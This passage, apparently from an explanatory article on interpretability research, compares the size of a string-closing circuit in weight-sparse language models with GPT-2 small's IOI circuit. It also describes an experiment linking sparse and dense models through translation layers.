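The nine edges for closing a string are single weights, whereas the testbed's 12 neurons have 512 weights each, or 6,144 in total. One attention head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, so the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 5.1 million, roughly half a million times as many as the string-closing circuit. This ratio doesn't measure how much more complicated IOI is. A circuit made of heads includes every weight in each head, and most of those weights may be irrelevant to the task.

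Sparse features can't be converted into a count of the language model's weights, because the weights that define them belong to the autoencoder.

Even if circuits in sparse and dense models were counted in the same unit, the models themselves would still differ. Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models specifically to have simple connections, and they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. A small circuit found in such a model describes only that model, and an ordinary model may do the same task in a more tangled way.

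The researchers first tried to connect sparse and dense models by training one of each together, with small translation layers between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents the type of quotation mark in a form that the translation layers can reach, but the experiment doesn't show how many of its weights are involved.
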